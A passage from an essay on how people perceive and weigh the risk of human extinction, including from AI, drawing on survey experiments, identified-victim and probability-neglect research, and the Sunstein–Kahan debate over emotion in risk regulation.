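| Very good future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

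Parfit's prediction was right about the public. Most people who saw the original version thought the first difference was greater.

Choosing the first difference doesn't make them equivalence theorists. In the original version, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Suppose a woman thinks the end of humanity would be a further loss as bad as three billion deaths. She should still say the first difference is greater, since 1.6 plus three is only 4.6. The further loss would have to be worse than 4.8 billion deaths for her to choose the second. So the result shows only that most people don't spontaneously treat the further loss as enormous. About a sixth of the British group and a third of the Oxford students ranked the outcomes differently and so never reached the second question. Some of them may have thought surviving in the ruins would be worse than dying,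 but the published rankings don't include their reasons.

Schubert and colleagues think that people feel strongly for the victims, concentrate on the immediate harm and neglect the long-term consequences. They expected people to feel less for zebras, and to focus less on immediate harm if humans were sterilized rather than killed. In both versions more people found extinction uniquely bad, though among Americans the effect of sterility narrowly missed statistical significance. Another possible explanation for the zebra result is that people are used to valuing animals as species, and may donate to save the zebra without ever having thought about the welfare of any particular zebra.

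The sterility version is close to Scheffler's infertile world, yet about half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the first difference was greater. One explanation is that sterility itself harms people, since many would have wanted children and nobody asked for their consent. To find out what is bad about extinction itself, the Center for Reducing Suffering recommends imagining an extinction without frustrated preferences, violated consent or lethal violence, but the sterility version removes only the violence.

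The reminder more than doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, and Schubert concludes in the blog post that lay opinions may be "relatively unstable". Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might agree with Parfit more often if they reflected more carefully, since participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder covered only one consideration, the long term. If the researchers had instead reminded people what it would be like to lose four out of every five people they knew, fewer might have found extinction uniquely bad.

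A clear majority of the public agreed with Parfit only in the last version, where the researchers told people that the future would be wonderful. A participant who expects the real future to be about as good as the present can accept that an extinction that prevented utopia would be uniquely bad, without thinking the same about extinction in 2040.

Most people devoted to reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad even without the description of utopia. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this view may be a key motive for taking up the cause. People may also learn it after joining, since Parfit's argument is well known in those circles. Only 28 people answered the original version, too few to estimate precisely what share hold the view.

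### A priority but not the highest

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (earlier titled *Beliefs about the end of humanity*), asked what people want done about the danger. Across five studies, they surveyed 2,004 Americans and 143 people in China. In the first three studies, between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within the next century would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The most strongly endorsed reasons it would be bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two concern further losses, beyond the deaths themselves, so people do recognise such losses when given a list.

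People also seem to care about humanity's continuation itself. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, members of the same group report that people prefer a longer future with fewer people alive at any time, such as a million for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more crowded one. They take this as evidence that people want humanity to continue, and not only because they want future people to be happy.

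The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. In July 2022, 63% of the Americans surveyed agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when other Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to come first. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

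Coleman and colleagues call these thresholds remarkably high, and say that many experts would put extinction first at far lower probabilities because so much is at stake. But the ranking is easier to defend if only people now alive count. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or 120 million over a century, so extinction ranks above car crashes by expected deaths, as it did for the participants. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If better healthcare could prevent a tenth of those deaths, it would save 600 million lives over the century, more than eliminating the 5% risk would. The right order also depends on how much spending would reduce each problem, which the participants had to guess.

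Two experiments tried to change people's priorities. In the first, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers when they chose between spending on preventing extinction and spending on problems such as healthcare or homelessness.

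In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most understood the lesson, with 85% getting at least two of three practice problems right. But they gave extinction no more priority than the untrained participants did, and their threshold for putting it first was about the same. Their median estimate of its probability was lower, at 5% rather than 12%, so they were less likely to think that extinction met their threshold. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may hold their priorities fairly rigidly, may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or may already have been doing something like multiplication.

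Even people who want to multiply may find extinction hard to reason about. Humanity has to survive every danger, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If it has a 50% chance of surviving one danger and an independent 90% chance of surviving another, it has a 45% chance of surviving both. Raising the 50% to 60% increases the overall chance to 54%, while raising the 90% to 100% increases it only to 50%. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) tested 2,072 participants on such decisions. Participants properly considered how much spending would reduce each risk, but they spent too little on the risks that humanity was less likely to survive.

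### One child, eight children and millions

None of these surveys measured whether people's feelings grow with the number of victims. Psychologists have studied that mostly through charitable donations. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. One version described food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi and gave similar figures for other countries. The other showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. People who received the statistics gave $1.17 on average, while those who received Rokia's photograph gave $2.83.

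Half of the participants first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. After the lesson, average donations were $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap only by reducing donations to Rokia. In another study, with 159 people, Rokia received $2.38 when she appeared alone and $1.43 when the statistics appeared beside her. In the last study, 165 people answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings before they saw the letter. The arithmetic group gave Rokia $1.19 and the feelings group gave her $2.34, while both groups gave about $1.50 in response to the statistics.

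In the first study, Small and colleagues asked participants how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, and found no significant difference between those who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics. This does not support the common interpretation of these results, that people feel for one child but not for millions. Feelings predicted the size of the gift best among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, so the difference in donations may come from how much people relied on their feelings. The two letters also differed in more than the number of victims. The letter about Rokia included her name, her picture and a promise that the money would change her life, and a donor might reasonably think that five dollars would do more to help one girl than to relieve a famine.

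Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov separated some of these factors. *Compassion Fade* reports that participants could help pay for the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight, and that the total sum needed was the same in both cases. Some participants received identifying details and others did not. *The identified victim effect* (2005) reports that a single identified child drew the largest contributions and the most distress, while identifying the members of a group made essentially no difference. Later researchers reported that compassion began to fade with the second child, since people gave less to two children than to one.

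Attempts to repeat these findings have mostly failed. FORRT, which keeps records of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia research, and it found no effect. When other researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 1,835 Americans and an imaginary five dollars, it made no difference whether there was one child or eight, or whether the children were identified. A 2016 analysis by Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found a weak correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The largest study they included had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman later corrected the pooled result for the tendency of journals to publish positive findings, and almost no effect remained.

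Some studies suggest that identifying a victim affects people's feelings more than their donations. In several of the experiments summarised in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture or description of a child raised emotion but not willingness to donate, though in one of the experiments willingness fell as the number of children rose. *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives* found both effects among nearly 4,000 participants, but the effect on donations was small. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people favoured identified victims when they were in a bad mood but not when they were in a good one. *The elusive power of the individual victim*, which found no advantage for appeals about one victim, suggests that differences between donors, such as how analytically they think, may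 explain some of the conflicting results. These explanations may be right, but they need to be tested separately, because people often look for special conditions when an effect fails to appear.

The failed replications undermine the claim that people care *less* as the number of victims rises. They are compatible with *scope insensitivity*, the failure of concern to grow with the number of victims, because participants still offered no more for eight children than for one. But that result is hard to interpret, since nobody could offer more than five dollars and a person might give the same amount to every good cause.

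The experiments give only limited support to Anders's view that feeling fails at the scale of a city. They also offer evidence on whether people feel more strongly as the death toll rises. Most people rank the outcomes correctly when they see them side by side, as over 80% of participants from the public did in the original version of Schubert and colleagues' experiment. But someone thinking about extinction by itself has no smaller disaster to compare it with.

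### Multiplying instead of feeling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Nate Soares now heads, discusses scope insensitivity in a 2008 essay on biases in judging global risks. He cites a survey in which separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. He argues that a brain can't produce grief thousands of times as strong as the grief at one funeral. He concludes that people have to use arithmetic to judge the scale of a disaster, because their determination to prevent it won't grow in proportion to the death toll.

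Soares makes a similar argument in *On Caring* (2014). He says that neither he nor anyone else can feel the size of large numbers, so he asks how much he would do for one bird covered in oil, multiplies by the number of birds, and treats the result as a better measure of how much they matter than his feelings. For Soares, caring about the world means acting on that result even though no feeling corresponds to it. This is perhaps the best defence of the calm person who gives extinction a 10% chance, since if she has done the multiplication and acts on it, she cares as much as anyone can.

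Their starting point is plausible, despite the poor record of the charity experiments. But it doesn't follow that a thousand deaths are a thousand times as bad as one. If people offer about $80 whether the number of birds is 2,000 or 200,000, they may be offering too little for the larger number, or too much for the smaller. They may also be stating what they would give to a good cause of that kind. Small and colleagues similarly say of Rokia that no amount is the correct one to give, and that the only bias they can identify is inconsistency.

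The case for multiplying has to come from ethics. Suppose an engineered plague has killed 999,999 people and is about to kill one more. Her death will take as much from her as if she were the only victim, and it would be absurd to tell her daughter that it hardly matters after so many others. If no death counts for less because of the others, the badness of the deaths increases in proportion to their number. One could object that each person dies only once, so the total isn't bad for anyone. But if a million deaths were therefore no worse than one, there would be no reason to save a million strangers rather than one, and very few people will accept that.

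Even if the badness of deaths adds up, that doesn't show that extinction is uniquely bad. For someone who counts only the people now alive, the death of everyone is 1.25 times as bad as the death of 80%, and the difference between no deaths and 80% dying is four times as large as the difference between 80% and everyone dying. Most participants judged the first difference to be larger, as they would have if they had multiplied, so it would be a mistake to blame scope insensitivity for the public's disagreement with Parfit. If Schubert and colleagues are right, people disagree with him because they feel a good deal for billions of victims, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large numbers leave them numb.

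To reach Parfit's conclusion by multiplication, a person has to count people who don't exist yet and believe it is a loss if they never do. Experiments with Rokia can't support that premise, because Rokia already exists and will suffer if nobody helps her. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of seven, close to the midpoint. A person could also reach Parfit's conclusion without multiplying, by believing that the end of humanity is a great loss in itself.

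The method also relies on feeling more than its supporters sometimes suggest, because feeling supplies the value of the single case that is then multiplied. Soares starts from his concern for one bird. People gave Rokia $2.83 if they had not heard of the research and $1.36 if they had read about it. Multiplied by the three million children in Malawi, those gifts become about $8.5 million and $4.1 million. The arithmetic does not show which figure is right, and few donors could pay either. Multiplying is more useful for comparing causes than for deciding how much to give, because an error in the starting value matters less when it affects both causes equally.

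It is also unclear whether people who calculate will do more. In the Rokia studies, calculation made people less generous, although a failed replication makes that finding doubtful. Coleman and colleagues' lesson in multiplication did not change people's priorities. Soares could answer that he is saying what people ought to do, and that a short lesson for paid survey participants is a poor test of a commitment someone has chosen. That is fair, but a person who adopts the method should check whether it is working by looking at her actions as well as her calculations.

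How much the method requires of her depends mostly on whom she counts. If she thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, the people now alive are enough to justify a great deal of effort. But if she thinks it is one in five million, she has to decide whether future people count before she can decide whether extinction deserves much of her attention.

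## An electric shock experiment and the dispute over emotion in risk policy

Calculating expected deaths means multiplying the number of possible deaths by their probability, and feelings may respond to probabilities as poorly as to numbers. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) compared how people treat small and large chances of outcomes that do and don't arouse strong feeling.

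In one study, participants stated the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a brief but painful electric shock. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reports the amounts from a 1999 version of the paper on that study.

| Outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

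A participant who multiplied the loss by its probability would have paid 20 cents to avoid the small chance of losing $20 and $19.80 to avoid the large one. Participants overrated the small chance, but their offers did rise with the probability. Their offers to avoid the shock barely rose, from $7 for a 1% chance to $10 for a 99% chance. If $7 was the right price for the 1% chance, avoiding the 99% chance should have been worth nearly $700, and if $10 was right for the 99% chance, avoiding the 1% chance was worth about ten cents. The experiment doesn't show which offer was the mistake. Some participants may not have had $700 to spare, but that can't be why they stopped at $10.

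Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred a prize that arouses little feeling when they were certain to get it, but a more exciting prize when the chance of winning was low. A general tendency to overrate small chances does not easily explain this. If someone gives a 1% chance the same exaggerated weight whatever the prize, that weight scales the value of both prizes equally, so her preference should stay the same. She can switch only if the weight depends on how much the prize excites her.

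Earlier experimenters had told volunteers the probability of an electric shock at the end of a countdown, and measured their fear by heart rate and skin conductance. Volunteers who expected a stronger shock were more aroused. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the stated probability did not affect arousal unless it was zero.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, calls this pattern probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that people with intense emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and give far too little weight to how likely it is. He doesn't claim that probability never matters to them.

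### Too much fear or none at all

Loewenstein and colleagues think the images people form explain much of this. Someone thinking about a shock imagines the same jolt whether its probability is 1% or 99%. If her fear comes from the image, it will be about as strong in both cases. The same may be true of extinction for someone who pictures it vividly, perhaps because of a film about killer robots. She might be equally afraid whether she thinks the probability is 10% or one in five million, although the first is 500,000 times the second. That would explain why some people are terrified of extinction but can't say how likely it is.

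Without a mental image of a harm, a person may feel no fear of it, however likely it is. Flood insurance is hard to sell, even with heavy subsidies. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance, and their higher expectation of another disaster doesn't fully explain the difference. Nobody has this kind of experience of human extinction. Sunstein also recognises that people who neglect probability may treat a risk as nonexistent when it is far from trivial.

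Evolution may make the second error more common. People quickly learn to fear snakes, spiders and heights, but feel little fear of cars, cigarettes and hamburgers, which kill many more of them. Loewenstein and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may also feel less fear of unfamiliar dangers, such as global warming, than their own judgement of the risk would warrant. The same may be true of AI, since a text box on a screen looks nothing like the dangers people quickly learn to fear.

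One person can make both errors in the same week. On Sunday she reads a detailed story about the last days of humanity and can't sleep. By Thursday the story has faded, and she feels nothing. She put the chance of extinction at 10% on both days, so at least one of her reactions was out of proportion.

Vivid images can also make people fear one part of a danger more than the whole. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people offered to pay more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, which includes terrorism. Similarly, someone may fear a swarm of armed drones more than extinction from AI in general, even though the drones are only one way it could happen.

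Fear that responds mostly to whether there is any risk, rather than to how large the risk is, would also distort people's priorities. In another study, people were willing to pay considerably more to eliminate a 5 in 10,000 risk of poisoning from an insect spray than to cut the risk from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second change prevents twice as many poisonings. No policy will reduce the risk of extinction to zero. A measure that cut it from 10% to 5% would save an expected 400 million of the people now alive, but might leave a frightened person just as frightened.

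### Why the gut and the head disagree

*Risk as Feelings* proposes that people react to a danger in two ways at once. They evaluate the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and they also react emotionally. The emotional reaction depends partly on that evaluation, but also on factors it leaves out, such as how vivid the harm is, how soon it may come and what mood the person is already in. The two reactions usually work together. When they conflict, Loewenstein and colleagues argue, feelings often determine what the person does.

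They distinguish *anticipatory* emotions, which people feel now about a risk, from *anticipated* emotions, which people expect to feel later. Economists had mostly studied the second kind, such as the regret someone expects to feel if she turns down a bet that then wins. People can't expect to regret extinction afterward, because nobody will be left to feel regret. A person might expect to feel terror in the final days, but if she expects the end to be sudden, only an emotion she feels beforehand can motivate her.

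Fear may come too late to affect a decision. In an experiment with students, 9 out of 58 agreed to tell a joke in front of a class the following week for $1. When the time came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. The researcher proposed that fear rises as a risky moment approaches. To test this, he showed some students in another group two minutes of a frightening film before they decided. Only 6% of them agreed to tell the joke, compared with 33% of those who hadn't seen the film.

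Fritz thinks it is fitting for anxiety to grow as the answer comes nearer, and people's anxiety does seem to grow this way. But the students knew the date of the class, whereas extinction from AI has no scheduled date. The last-minute fear that made the students reconsider might therefore never come, or might come after the important decisions had been made.

Research on anxious people also raises doubts about whether fear would protect humanity. Psychologists asked people to choose between more and less risky options. People with more anxious temperaments were much more cautious when choosing for themselves, but anxiety made no difference when they chose for an imaginary other person. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that personal fear doesn't automatically make someone careful with other people's lives. An engineer who is frightened for herself may move away from the city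 or save more money, and still keep building the system that frightens her.

### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

Feelings can affect how people estimate a risk as well as how they react to it. People use the affect heuristic when they judge how risky or beneficial something is by how they feel about it. This saves effort because a general impression of nuclear power, for example, comes to mind faster than accident statistics. If people judge both risk and benefit by the same feeling, we would expect them to consider the things they like both safer and more useful than the things they dislike.

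Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, point out that in reality risk and benefit tend to go together, because people don't put up with a very dangerous activity that does no good. To test whether feeling reverses this relationship in people's judgments, they had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and surfing. About half the students had no time limit. The others had 5.2 seconds for each item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The researchers reasoned that people in a hurry can't weigh pros and cons, so they rely more on feeling.

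For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between students' ratings of its benefit and its risk. A correlation of −1 would mean that risk ratings fell in perfect step as benefit ratings rose, and zero would mean no such relation. The average correlation was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks it went from 0.07 to −0.71, and for nuclear power from −0.07 to −0.30. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. But when the researchers calculated a correlation across the items for each student, the averages were −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Because there were so few students, the effect of time pressure may be much smaller or larger than measured.

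A second experiment tested the cause more directly. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated three technologies, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After a passage about the good safety record of nuclear power, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of ten. The average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not discuss them. A sensible inference from the lower risk would have reduced the benefit rating instead. If society tolerates a dangerous technology, it is probably getting something valuable in return, so a student who learns that nuclear power is safer than she thought has less reason to assume that its benefits are large.

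The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half of the time. When they did, the other rating moved as Finucane and colleagues predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%.

Even a moderate tendency of this kind should worry people who have opinions about AI. The argument that AI could kill everyone and the argument that it could cure most diseases both start from the claim that it will become extremely capable. Someone who thinks AI is a useless fad and also likely to destroy humanity may have good reasons for both opinions, or she may just dislike AI. Someone who thinks it is wonderful and perfectly safe should be equally suspicious of his own views. The calm person can check whether her low fear comes from years of enjoying her work, and whether that enjoyment has also affected her estimate of the probability.

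### A card game that seems to need feeling

Even if feelings lead people to ignore probabilities and confuse usefulness with safety, people may not judge better without them. The best-known evidence for this comes from the *Iowa gambling task*, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues used to study people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

In a 1997 study, players with and without brain damage turned over cards from four decks, trying to win as much pretend money as possible. Cards in two of the decks paid $100 and cards in the other two paid $50, but the $100 decks also contained occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose overall. Both groups began by trying all four decks, and both avoided the $100 decks just after a big loss. Those with brain damage went back to them sooner and often went bankrupt,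 although they reportedly wanted to win and understood the game. Only the players without brain damage showed a change in skin conductance just before they drew from a $100 deck.

Damasio concluded that the body marks options as good or bad, and that people who lack these *somatic markers* can know that a choice is risky without being deterred by it. The calm person's situation seems similar, but the patients' injuries affected their decisions generally. She still plans for retirement and keeps her appointments, so whatever separates her belief about extinction from her feelings doesn't have such a broad effect.

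Loewenstein and colleagues note that brain damage may impair several abilities at once, so the patients' lack of fear may not have caused their bad choices. They also point out that the patients lost because of how the experimenters stacked the decks. If the frightening decks had paid better on average, the patients would have won more than everyone else. Similarly, people who keep their retirement savings in bonds for fear of the stock market can end up with much less money.

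Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the interpretation more directly in 2004. Damasio's group had claimed that healthy players start choosing the better decks before they can say which ones are better, and concluded that the body must be guiding them. Maia and McClelland questioned healthy players in more detail during the game and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks to prefer. If the players already knew, a hidden bodily signal isn't needed to explain their choices. This removes the most striking reason for thinking that the body guides people before they know what to choose, but it doesn't explain the patients' behaviour or show that feeling is useless.

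Any evidence the game provides about feeling comes from a task with constant feedback, in which players draw, lose, feel bad and draw again. Suppose the experimenters added a deck that pays $1,000 a card but has a 1% chance, on every draw, of ending the game for everyone. A player who drew from it twenty times would have about an 82% chance of coming to no harm. If she did, all her experience would suggest that it was the best deck on the table.

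People who have spent years developing AI without a catastrophe are in the same position as that player. Their calm may be a correct response to their experience so far, but it is very weak evidence about a loss that can happen only once. Smaller accidents can provide some feedback, but mostly about the risk of other accidents of that size.

### Whether governments should follow public fear

Sunstein's main concern is law. He argues that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people demand government action even if the danger is very unlikely, and politicians respond. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* similarly argues that people may value eliminating one risk almost as much as eliminating another that is twenty times as likely. They then give up too much to eliminate the less likely risk, and governments do the same on their behalf.

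In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) concludes that sensible policy will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people. He argues that an agency should estimate how many people a danger is likely to kill, compare that with the cost of regulation, and be ready to defend the comparison in court. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) say in *Fear of Democracy* that he wants to delegate such decisions to experts who don't have to answer to frightened voters.

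Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, accepts that emotion shapes how people see risks but thinks Sunstein misunderstands its role. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, he calls Sunstein's picture the "irrational weigher" theory, because it assumes that people try to weigh costs and benefits but do it badly. Kahan thinks people are often judging what it would mean for their society to accept a danger, and whether that would honour or insult their values. A person who is horrified by a new gun law, or by the lack of one, may not be estimating deaths. On this view, emotion is how she perceives which position fits what she cares about.

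Kahan draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes emotions as judgements of value. On this view, fear is the accurate judgement for someone who values her own or another person's well-being and sees it threatened, and people who don't feel it then lack a kind of discernment. Kahan's view is harsher on the calm person than Fritz's. Fritz thinks her feelings don't fit the danger, but not that she fails to understand it. Kahan's view is probably too harsh, because she can say what would be lost and why it matters, which is better evidence of discernment than a racing heart.

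Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that a society committed to democracy can't simply dismiss public views of risk as mental errors, but Sunstein disagrees. Slovic also co-authored the time-pressure study, so people who accept the same evidence about the affect heuristic can still disagree about how much weight the law should give to public feeling.

Kahan's argument is stronger when people disagree about values, and Sunstein's is stronger when they disagree about facts. Whether a particular AI system would escape human control doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about progress, capitalism or the proper limits of the state. If a person's views on those things change her estimate of the danger, she has made a mistake, and respect for her values is no reason to share it. But statistics can't settle what a society should be willing to risk, for what purpose and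 on whose authority.

Huang (2008), in *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation*, credits Kahan's account with recognising how differently people of different ages, races and genders see risks. These differences are a reason to consult all these groups, but they also mean that the public's emotions rarely support a single policy. Kahan (2005), in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, suggests in defence of his opponent, Sunstein, that talk of costs and benefits may help people with conflicting values avoid fighting over them. A parliament that can't agree on what AI means for human dignity might therefore still agree on how many deaths to expect from it.

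Sabine Roeser, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, gives emotion a narrower role. She holds that moral emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people notice morally important features of a risk, including unfairness and lack of consent, which calculations of expected harm leave out. Jonas similarly used fear to discover what people value, but Roeser's point applies to how a risk comes about as well as to what might be lost. A person can be indignant about a danger she doesn't expect to suffer herself.

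### A 1% chance that nobody agreed to

Suppose several companies are knowingly building an AI system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Almost none of the eight billion people at risk have agreed to take that risk.

On Sunstein's approach, a 1% risk of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which people can recognize as enormous without being frightened. American regulators generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, preventing those deaths would be worth at least $800 trillion, or six to seven years of world output. Values suited to poorer countries would reduce the total, but it would remain far larger than the cost of most regulations. Cost-benefit analysis would therefore support strict rules for companies, although its critics sometimes assume that it must favor lenient ones. The public might be more lenient because they have no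 mental image of the danger.

The project could still pass the analysis if the system would otherwise save 100 million lives, as in the example contrasting Jonas's rule with a calculation of expected lives. Counting future generations would reverse that result, but most agencies give little weight to people who might be born in a thousand years.

Much also depends on whether anyone can know that the figure is 1%. Sunstein distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. In a footnote to *Probability Neglect*, he allows that people facing uncertainty might do well to concentrate on the worst case. Some sceptics about AI extinction say both that nobody can estimate the probability and that frightened people are irrational because the probability is so low. If the first claim is true, they have no basis for the second, and by Sunstein's account a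 focus on the worst case may be reasonable.

Kahan would care most about what a society says about itself by letting a few companies gamble with everyone's lives. Someone who is appalled by this may be correctly perceiving that the project conflicts with her belief that people should have a say in what happens to them, and she needn't be neglecting the other 99%. But others will be thrilled by the same project. They may see it as bold and admire the people attempting it. Their excitement expresses their values as much as her horror expresses hers, and Kahan's theory doesn't determine whose values should prevail. He does think that deliberation can educate emotions, so he might ask both sides to talk. The enthusiasts would then have to explain, among other things, why their love of daring entitles them to risk the lives of other people's children.

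Roeser's account is strongest on the lack of consent. An asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone would carry the same expected deaths as the companies' project, and fear would be equally fitting. Indignation fits only the project, because someone is imposing the danger, keeping most of the profit and sharing the risk with people who will gain little. A calculation that treats the two cases as equal leaves out this difference, which many people would notice by getting angry.

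A person can notice the wrong without being angry, and can calmly object that nobody asked her. Emotion may be how most people first become aware of the wrong, but it may not be what makes the objection correct.

People who are indignant about a risk can neglect its probability as easily as people who fear it. Every driver imposes some risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, so if lack of consent were enough to condemn a risk, all driving would be wrong. The companies' project is much worse partly because the risk is so much larger. Few people would tolerate a driver who had a 1% chance of killing each person in town, however useful the trip was. Indignation can show that someone owes the public an explanation, but people need to know the probability of harm to judge how good that explanation has to be.

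### Fear and complacency as sources of bad law

An article in New Humanist warns that fear of superintelligent AI can "harden law into tyranny", as frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, doing damage before the fear fades. The investor Peter Thiel warned early on that frightened governments might overregulate AI. He has money in AI companies, but that doesn't make him wrong. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) describes how the legal system often responds when terrorism makes the public more afraid than the expected harm justifies. A government that believed extinction was near could claim reasons for surveillance and secrecy that no terrorist threat has provided.

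But complacency also harms people, including those who lost uninsured houses to floods and those who died of smoking without much fear of it. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein treats neglect as a problem alongside hysteria, and suggests that people protect themselves better when reminded of cases in which things went wrong. Nobody can remind people of an earlier human extinction, so reminders of this danger would have to use smaller disasters or imagined ones.

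More fear won't always correct complacency, either. At a state fair, researchers showed visitors films about smoking and lung cancer that were mildly, moderately or very frightening. Those who saw the most frightening film cut down more on smoking but were less willing to have an X-ray, perhaps because they preferred not to know what it would show. Someone who stops reading about AI because it upsets her is reacting in the same way, and so would a government that cancelled an inquiry because its findings might cause alarm.

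People can usually repeal a bad law but can't reverse extinction, which is a good reason to accept some needless laws. It doesn't justify accepting every law that a frightened person proposes, for the same reason that Anders's talk of putting the annihilators in danger was alarming. Some laws are also hard to repeal, especially those that give a government the means to silence their opponents.

The New Humanist article says that new AI laws should be debated in public, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It praises the European Union's AI Act on several of these points but criticizes it for having no clauses that would end it on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it. Even a terrified parliament can meet these conditions, for example by giving companies a right of appeal.

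An expiry date needs care, though. Loewenstein and colleagues describe public panics in which concern rises suddenly, usually without any sudden change in the danger, and then collapses just as abruptly. (Whether the alarm of September 2026 was a panic in this sense depends on whether the danger had changed.) If a law on AI comes up for renewal three years after a panic, legislators may let it lapse because people are no longer frightened, even if the probability of extinction has doubled. They would do better to write into the law, while they are still worried, what evidence would justify ending it.

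## Two AI researchers whose belief came before their fear

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, accepted an argument that AI may kill everyone but noticed that he wasn't afraid. For years, he took his calm as a sign that the argument was wrong. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he explains why he came to trust that calm less.

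Carlsmith first heard about the risk from AI at a picnic in 2013, and laughed. He later read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but the danger didn't feel real to him. He pictured nuclear war as charred cities and poisoned ash, and pandemics as sores and body bags, but for AI he had only microscopic robots, which he wasn't good at imagining. Late one night at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked for a time, he asked a man in the kitchen how to picture AI killing everyone, and the man said "whirling knives".

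Some of the people Carlsmith met through this work were frightened or depressed. Many others weren't, and he didn't think they were deliberately protecting themselves. They were convinced intellectually, but at a gut level they still expected life to go on as normal. At the time, he thought this was a reason to doubt their explicit reasoning. Gut feelings can be more accurate than explicit reasoning. For example, a person might find no fault in an investment proposal but feel uneasy about the man selling it, and turn out to be right, because her unease draws on experience with other salesmen that she can't put into words. Carlsmith still thinks gut feelings can be useful in this way. He also warns that people who urge others to ignore their gut feelings are sometimes trying to get past a sound defence, and for that reason he asks readers to be more wary than usual of his own argument.

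But the uneasy investor is reacting to something about the salesman, whereas Carlsmith was struck mostly by his lack of feeling about AI. A person who feels nothing may not have reacted to anything. If so, her calm is not evidence of safety, just as calm about the bomb was not evidence of safety on Anders's account.

### What soldiers and patients learn

Carlsmith gives two examples of people whose gut feelings lag behind what they know. Young men going off to war, surrounded by flags and smiling relatives, may say that they expect the trenches to be unpleasant and that they will probably see friends die. They come home with a very different idea of war. Some enlisted with false beliefs, but others had true beliefs that they held only in the abstract. Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, told Carlsmith that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in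 1935, and that abstractness is a feature of a person's mind, not of the world.

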